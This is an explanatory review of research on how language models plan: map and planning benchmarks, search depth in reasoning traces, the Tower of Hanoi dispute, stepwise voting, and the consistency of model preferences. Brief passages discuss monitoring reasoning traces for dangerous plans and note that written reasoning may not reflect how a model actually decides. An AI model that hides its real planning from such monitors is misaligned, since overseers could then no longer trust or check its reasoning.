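In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, several classic experiments, including the two-step task. Its choices showed the pattern that researchers associate with planning. But small changes to the wording of other problems caused large errors, so it may have relied partly on text about similar experiments. The two-step pattern isn't clear evidence of planning even in people, and GPT-3 is now many generations old.

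In 2023, Ida Momennejad and colleagues introduced CogEval, a method for testing whether language models can learn and use maps. They described networks of connected places to eight models, including GPT-4, and wrote new descriptions so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. The models managed some simple maps, but on others they invented connections, took needlessly long routes or went round in circles.

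PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a model can write a complete plan that works. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of its Blocksworld problems. On four other sets of PlanBench problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports average success rates of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and 77% for the smaller GPT-5 mini, without help from other software. The benchmark is no longer very demanding. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

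Corrêa and colleagues made a harder test of 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They compared the models with conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes per problem.

| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional program | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
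| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The problems were new, so memorized solutions can't explain these results, but memorized methods might explain some of them. When the names were random, Gemini recognized four of the eight domains. It solved seven fewer problems in those four than it had with normal names, and also seven fewer in the four it never recognized, so recognizing a domain doesn't seem to have reduced the drop much. The test accepted any working plan, regardless of length. Conventional programs are still much better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power.

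### Writing out moves without using them

Researchers can study how models reach their answers by examining the reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. People plan an estimated four to six moves ahead in this game. The researchers avoided chess and Go because models' training data contains so much about those games.

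The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with four games between each pair. Some companies release only summaries of their models' traces, so the researchers analyzed the 14 models with complete traces, mostly versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. GPT-5 converted 9,696 traces into search trees by listing each move the model considered and the replies it anticipated. When a person converted 140 of the traces by hand, the maximum depth matched GPT-5's in 98.6% of them and the entire tree matched in 75%. Most of the mismatches were small.

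The models' average maximum search depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, with a mean of 1.8. Models with larger search trees tended to win more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more on its high reasoning setting than on its medium one. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth, depth didn't improve the prediction. But the analysis can't separate their effects precisely, because it included only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

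The estimates of how far ahead people and language models look are also not directly comparable. The estimate for people came from fitting a model to their moves, while the one for language models counts only what they wrote. People in the earlier study said they looked less far ahead than the fitted model suggested, so the gap might shrink if researchers measured both the same way.

The more surprising result concerns the deeper moves that models did write down. Chen and colleagues compared several rules for turning a search tree into a choice, all using an evaluation function that counts patterns such as three in a row. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward, assuming that each player picks their best move. The myopic rule scores only the position after each first move. A third rule mixes the two:

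V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(s′)

Here h(s) is the evaluation function's score for position s, s′ is the position after the next player's best move, and γ is the weight on deeper positions.

Suppose one move looks worth 2.3, but the opponent has a reply that lowers its value to 0.3. Another move looks worth 1.8, and the trace doesn't explore any replies to it. The myopic rule picks the first move, and the full-tree rule picks the second. The mixed rule switches to the second move once γ exceeds 0.25.

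The researchers fitted each rule to the 13 models that had enough data. The myopic rule predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. Tree search had predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule.

The result was slightly less extreme when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with an evaluation function that made fewer assumptions about which patterns matter. The value of γ was zero for ten of the models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so deeper moves may have some influence in those three. A myopic player can still defend itself, because the opponent's threats are already visible in the position after its own move. Models that gave those threats more weight won more often.

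The researchers then edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again.

| Edit to the trace | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the final decision | 0% to 2% |
| Also remove everything about the chosen move | 32% to 60% |
| Put back only the paragraphs about the first move itself | 3% to 5% |
| Put back deeper paragraphs as well | 2% to 4% |

The trace clearly affects the choice, but restoring the deeper paragraphs made almost no further difference. This test is imperfect, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move could still contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by looking deeper. The fitted rules separately support the same conclusion, so I think it is probably right for these models in this game.

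It is less clear why a model would write out moves and then not use them. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or may have learned not to rely on their predictions of distant positions. That could be sensible, since some game programs play worse when they search deeper with unreliable estimates. The study covered one game and did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026.

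### Planning without writing anything down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs a fixed sequence of calculations called a forward pass. Any planning that the model doesn't write out has to happen within these passes.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model can complete in one pass. Each problem used a star-shaped network, with several equally long branches leading from a center. The model received a list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the center, so the model has to trace the whole route. With five branches, guessing is right 20% of the time.

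The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it feedback only on the final answer. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, so they showed it solved examples instead and turned off its written reasoning.

| Model | Longest route found |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | 7 steps |

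These figures are generous, because to pass, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing at one of the branch counts tested. GPT-5.4 managed five steps without examples.

The limit seems to come mainly from the difficulty of discovering the method. Models trained directly on routes of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on shorter routes could sometimes handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps when their training included easy problems as well as hard ones. Models that the researchers trained to write out each step solved 20-step problems after only 20 rounds of training updates. CogEval also tested route-finding, so some of the early failures may have come from models having to answer without writing out enough steps.

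The study used only one kind of network, and real problems often contain clues that make a full search unnecessary. If the limit applies more widely, models will have to write down their reasoning on complex problems, which would help people who monitor that reasoning for signs of dangerous plans. But the four-in-a-row results show that written reasoning can also contain planning that has little effect on what the model does.

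A model's plans may also change as it writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that models start with a biased plan because prompts written by people differ from the text that models produce, and that the plan should improve as a model adds its own text. The researchers tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

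In one experiment, the models wrote lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and the researchers tried to predict later guesses from the models' internal activity. They predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones, and their predictions improved as the lists went on. This fits the theory, but the researchers had turned off the randomness in the models' output. Models often repeat themselves under that setting, which would also make later numbers easier to predict.

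In the other experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers and had to continue the series. When the true average was 10, the first number Llama added averaged −1.9, and later ones moved back towards 10. When Llama saw 64 numbers it had produced itself, the first number it added averaged 9.4. Qwen started closer to the true average, and whether the numbers were random or its own made no statistically significant difference to its first number at any of the seven averages tested. The evidence is therefore mixed, and continuing a list of numbers is a very different task from choosing between actions.

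### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Giving the models the solution method didn't help. The researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

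Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections:

- **Output limits.** A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. Some models said that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the study had counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.
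- **Knowing the method.** When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that output limits couldn't explain the other failures. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40, and the full answer would have taken only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen also acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before models reached the limit.

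Both sides seem partly right, because the models had a correct method for solving the puzzle but couldn't reliably carry it out. A small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy appear to collapse suddenly as disks are added. A solver that gets 99% of moves right has a 73% chance of completing a five-disk puzzle without an error, an 8% chance with eight disks and a 0.003% chance with ten.

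Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy. They argue that a model with genuine reasoning ability would get worse gradually. But they also point out that the chance of success shrinks with every additional step, and in the Tower of Hanoi this produces an abrupt drop even for a solver that understands the puzzle perfectly, which weakens their argument.

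Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Occasional slips therefore don't explain all of its failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the crossing puzzle appears less often in training data. That puzzle may also require more search. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but people get stuck on river crossings when the right move looks like a step backward.

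### Getting through a million moves

If the main problem is slips, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by asking for one move at a time. Each request included only the information needed for that move, and the system repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing correctly is:

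P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 99%, compared with almost zero without voting.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model picks the correct move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of a correct move to 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a puzzle where two rows of checkers have to swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini got most steps right, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, even with the solution strategy in its prompt. Voting on single moves mostly failed with more than 11 checkers on each side. When votes disagreed, the researchers had the model write out eight steps at a time, and it could then solve puzzles with 13 on each side. Writing further ahead helped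 the model choose its next move in this puzzle, unlike in four-in-a-row.

Models have also done longer and harder work than most of these puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5, without any tools, could write a working plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption about logic puzzles described in the first section, is false.

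These achievements don't contradict the puzzle results. A plan that long requires a very low error rate, but not necessarily a deep search. Proof checkers and software tests can catch a model's mistakes and let it try again. In the puzzle studies, models usually had no such help, and one wrong move ruined the answer. The puzzle results therefore don't set a limit on how long a task models can complete. We also can't infer from a long proof how far ahead a model looks, because it can build the proof from many short pieces and check each one.

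### Does predicting a shortcut mean having it?

Some models are trained to imitate human choices. Binz and colleagues built one called Centaur (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the two-step task's story from spaceships to magic carpets.

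This makes Centaur useful for predicting what people will do, but it isn't evidence that Centaur takes the same shortcuts. A list of the route most volunteers took in each six-box maze problem could be used to predict that people avoid routes with large losses, but the list can't prune because it doesn't search. Centaur might simulate a search that stops at large losses, or it might have learned which routes people tend to avoid, and its accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

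Critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. A model can therefore reproduce many human choices without the memory limit that may cause some of them. To test whether a model prunes, researchers would have to ask it to earn as many points as possible, rather than predict a person's choices, and then vary the rewards that come after the losses.

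## Should AI systems be expected to depart from expected utility in the same ways?

Computation isn't free for AI systems either, which suggests an argument for expecting them to plan as imperfectly as people do:

1. No physical agent can compute the exact best plan for every problem.
2. The best policy that an agent can actually run therefore takes shortcuts.
3. Training and design push AI systems towards good policies that they can run.
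4. AI systems will therefore take shortcuts like ours.

The argument holds for large enough problems, where no machine can plan exactly and a good policy has to leave some possibilities unexamined. But in the earlier experiments, people made many of their mistakes on small problems. A computer can easily solve the six-box maze exactly, so people's pruning in that maze is no reason to expect a machine to prune there too.

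The claim about training is less certain. If a developer rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise long ones, training doesn't push a model to stop thinking early. Language models also begin by learning to predict text, most of it written by people, and can pick up habits that save people effort but don't reduce the model's computation. Training can leave serious flaws even in very strong systems, such as the Go programs that misjudge rings of stones.

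The conclusion needs two more assumptions: that thinking takes about as much from the machine as from a person, relative to the rewards, and that both face similar environments. In the earlier pruning example, with a hidden reward of +15 or −15, someone who gives up 4 points for each look should prune after losses above 7. A program that gives up 0.01 points for each look should prune only after losses above 14.98, when there is almost nothing left to gain. If the hidden reward were +140 or −140, even the person should keep looking after any loss up to 132.

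When both assumptions hold, machines can end up planning like people, as Chen, Callaway and colleagues' neural network did in the eye-tracking task.

### What more computing power buys

Much faster hardware lets a program search only a few steps further ahead. With 30 moves available at each step, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds log 1,000 / log 30, or about two steps. If the program always examines the strongest move first, alpha-beta pruning cuts the number of positions in a search of d steps from about 30^d to about 30^(d/2). The same increase in computing power then adds about four steps.

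| Increase in computing power | Extra steps, full search | Extra steps, ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 million times | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 billion times | 6.1 | 12.2 |

A better evaluation function can help far more than searching deeper. In the ten-turn payment game, an agent that correctly estimated the unpaid debt needed to look only one turn ahead. With a perfect evaluation function, one step of search would be enough in any problem. Chess and Go programs have moved toward better evaluation. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, relied on alpha-beta search, whereas AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, as Kuperwajs and colleagues describe.

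Splitting a problem into parts can reduce computation even more. A plan of 12 moves with 30 options each has about 530 quadrillion possible sequences. If the plan consists of four independent parts of three moves each, a planner has to check only 4 × 30³ = 108,000 sequences, about five trillion times fewer. The reduction shrinks quickly when the parts affect one another.

More capable systems will therefore probably still estimate values and divide problems into parts. They may do both much better than people, and divide problems in places that make no sense to us.

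### Different limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human intelligence to a short life, a single brain and the lack of any way to copy thoughts between brains. People have less than a million hours in which to learn. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Developers can also add processors to an AI system or copy what one system has learned directly into another.

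These differences affect what a good plan looks like. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube memorize dozens or hundreds of short routines, work through subgoals such as completing one side, and need about 50 moves. Computers have found solutions of 20 moves or fewer from every starting position, but the table of these solutions is gigantic and has little structure that a person could learn. Go experts have likewise called some programs' play alien because the experts couldn't identify the goal behind particular moves.

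Griffiths argues that subgoals are a product of limited computation, and that an agent with enough computation could plan all the way to the end without them. That is true for the cube, but in larger problems, where each extra step makes the search 30 times larger, no machine is likely to have enough.

Every token of reasoning an AI system generates takes money and time, and long inputs take up memory. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens, and higher effort settings often improved accuracy only slightly. Training is very expensive, but a developer pays for it once and can spread the expense over billions of uses, which favours relying on stored knowledge over fresh search.

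The table gives predictions based on these costs alone. A language model might also copy a human shortcut that it doesn't need.

| Human shortcut | Prediction for AI systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only a few steps ahead | Recurs in large problems, vanishes in small ones | Large trees outgrow any computer |
| Relying on habit | Recurs | Stored values are quick to use after training |
| Stopping at a good enough plan | Recurs where thinking has a price | Extra search eventually gains less than it costs |
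| Searching promising branches first | Recurs | It saves computation at any speed |
| Planning forwards from the start | Weakens | A program can search backwards when that is shorter |
| Pruning after large losses | Mostly vanishes | A program can check what might follow the loss |
| Ignoring unlikely outcomes | Weakens | Faster machines can cover more outcomes |
| Planning by subgoals | Recurs in long tasks | Splitting a problem saves more than faster hardware |
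| Reusing stored sequences | Recurs | Storage is cheap, and a good routine can replace search |
| Leaving details off a mental map | Weakens | Machines can hold more, though long inputs still cost money |

The predictions are least certain for machines with limits like ours. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, Griffiths' example, might need many of the same shortcuts as a person.

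### Do models think longer about harder problems?

Models that write reasoning traces can put more work into some problems than others. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared people and models on seven kinds of problem and found that problems that took people longer also led to longer traces, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between trace length and human time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the seven kinds.

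In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suspect that models write more about harder problems because they imitate their training data, which pair such problems with longer demonstrations. A model could learn to do this without using the extra text. When Vankov and colleagues changed the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces, its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks.

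Hu and Wang tested two models from the same family at three effort settings and found that the match with people stayed almost constant. They concluded that the setting only caps the length of a trace, and that training determines how a model divides its effort between problems. But the setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so the experiment shows little about what extra thinking does for arithmetic.

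Hu and Wang also cite evidence against the imitation theory. Models that learned by copying another model's traces had an average correlation with human times of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied, which had learned from rewards. If copied lengths explained the match with human times, copying should have preserved it better. However, the copies may have been less capable in other ways, which could explain part of the drop.

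The match doesn't hold on every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it when people and models chose between explanations, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found it in content moderation dilemmas. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words.

Even when people and models agree on which problems are hard, they may give up at different points. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts tended to be longer than their successful ones and contained more hedging. Wang suggests that people quit when further work looks unpromising, whereas models may keep treating another step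 as worthwhile. We would expect this if training penalized token use only lightly. But each model tried each puzzle only once, and when Wang analysed the models separately on a relational reasoning task, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones.

### Too much thinking, or too little

A model can do a lot of unnecessary reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a model skip its reasoning and write several answers instead. On a set of mathematical proofs, where software could pick out a correct answer, this method solved 36.4% of problems, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full reasoning, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

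A model can also stop too soon. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, MedGemma 27B answered 58.1% of medical questions correctly when it had to write at least 128 tokens of reasoning, and 80.1% when it had to write at least 1,024. Another problem, according to evidence cited by Oh and Gobet (2025) in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, is that models seldom recover from a poor opening line of reasoning, which lowers accuracy by roughly 20%. According to *How AI agents search*, agents that look up information usually repeat themselves less when they reach a correct answer, although the differences are small.

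Developers can address both problems by charging for thought during training. Oh and Gobet describe a method that De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024, which rewards a reasoning trace as follows:

Reward = ln P(correct answer with the trace) − ln P(correct answer without it) − γ · tokens

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001. If reasoning raises P from 20% to 80%, ln P rises by ln 4 = 1.39, which offsets the penalty on about 1,390 tokens. If reasoning raises P only from 90% to 99%, ln P rises by 0.095, which offsets the penalty on about 95 tokens. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. The method is close to the resource-rational objective, except that the developer sets the penalty instead of estimating it from behaviour.

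### Cost or imitation?

Some human-like errors in language models look more like imitation of people than a way to save computation. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported in 2023 that as early models grew, they began to make the mistakes people make on problems like the bat and ball, and that ChatGPT then largely stopped making them. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that several models, like people, also did better on the card problem when the rule was realistic. A model does about the same amount of calculation per token whether the rule is realistic or abstract, so failing the abstract version doesn't save computation. The model more likely learned the pattern from text.

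Researchers can separate the two explanations with the strict test described earlier for people, which changes both the rewards and the penalty for thinking. Suppose a model in the pruning example stops looking after losses above 7 when each look carries a 4-point penalty. The table shows the largest loss after which it would keep looking if it weighed the penalty, if it had copied a habit of stopping at a fixed loss, or if it had copied a habit of stopping at a fixed share of the possible gain.

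| Change | Weighs costs | Fixed habit | Proportional habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Price falls from 4 to 1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Rewards five times larger, same price | 67 | 7 | 35 |
| Rewards and price both five times larger | 35 | 7 | 35 |

The bottom row can't show whether a model weighs costs or follows a proportional habit, so researchers need to vary the price and the stakes separately.

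A test also has to actually penalize the model for using tokens. Mentioning a penalty in the prompt doesn't impose one, and a prompt about high stakes might lead the model to imitate a person who is trying hard. The most convincing test would be to train copies of the same model with different penalties per token. Researchers can also vary the token budget, but they have to check that the model uses the extra tokens. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated attempts at the same problem and measuring accuracy at each budget.

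A model that still takes a shortcut when given more computation may have copied it from people, or it may have learned it when computation was scarce and kept it. People's pruning might similarly be a reflex that once saved effort. Systems that learn without human data can help distinguish these explanations, because a Go program that learned only by playing itself can't have copied a shortcut from people.

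Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, ran an experiment that does vary the budget. Fourteen models chose between baskets of prizes and could pay a fee to reveal their values. Researchers had previously used this task to test resource-rational theories of people. In some rounds the game offered a default basket. People accepted it 88% of the time, and chose the equivalent basket 51% of the time when there was no default. Several models, including GPT-4o, accepted the default every time.

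More reasoning reduced this effect. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, but less often than people did at medium effort. It also became less likely to follow suggestions of a random basket. We would expect this if the model were following cues to save computation. Prompting models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them examples of human play. But GPT-5's default rounds cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium.

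### Do models become more consistent as they improve?

An agent can't maximize expected utility unless its preferences are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot. Larger models had clearer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

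The researchers then fitted a utility model that allows for random variation:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 92% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a similar method with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

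These results support the view that capable models come to resemble expected-utility maximizers. But the method can hide inconsistency, because Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), all but one of the open-weight models tended to favour whichever option came first. The models had few preference cycles, but their choices violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative appeal of the first two.

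The inconsistencies may also have a pattern. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices follow a single ranking with equal noise for every outcome, it will pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more violations of this rule than such a ranking could explain, in every model and dataset it tested. However, Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, which can break the rule even with a single ranking, so the finding is evidence against a simpler formula than theirs.

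Maximizing expected utility also takes more than a consistent ranking. The agent has to value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes and act on that value. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behavior.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour over longer stretches of work. They divided each model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

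Error = bias² + variance

They use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 6 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 14 the other half averages 11, so its bias² is 1 and its variance is 9. Its total error is lower, at 10, but its error-incoherence is 90%.

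The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain it. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in most models, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

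On one reading of this evidence, models acquire stable goals as they improve, and their remaining mistakes are noise that better checking can remove. On the other, people give more capable models longer and harder tasks, and the noise grows with task length. Hägele and colleagues favour the second reading and expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

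The two readings are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still pursue them erratically. Bias can still be harmful when variance makes up a large share of the error. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers trained capable models on a badly specified goal. The models they tested are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the trends matter more than the exact figures.

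### Which departures could persist?

As AI systems get stronger, their shortfalls on any fixed task should shrink. A system that can search the whole six-box maze should earn the maximum. But every system will still miss better plans on new and larger problems, and people will keep giving stronger systems harder problems.

Framing effects also seem to shrink with capability and effort, but they can return when a model runs at lower effort. GPT-5 resisted defaults at medium effort but accepted nearly all of them at minimal effort, and a company that runs thousands of agents has good reason to choose the cheaper setting. We should therefore expect framing effects to depend on both the model and how much computation it uses for a decision.

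There is less evidence about time inconsistency. Variation between separate attempts isn't enough to show it, because an agent might stick to whichever plan it starts with. But an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step, with a 5% chance of wrongly switching each time, has a 36% chance of keeping the plan for 20 steps. Recording the plan and requiring a good reason to change it would help. A better evaluation function would also help if the cause is a short horizon rather than noise.

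Researchers could use the payment game as a simple test by asking a model on turn 5 what it plans to do on turn 8, then checking whether it does. Repeating the test with different token budgets would show whether more reasoning makes the model keep to its plans.
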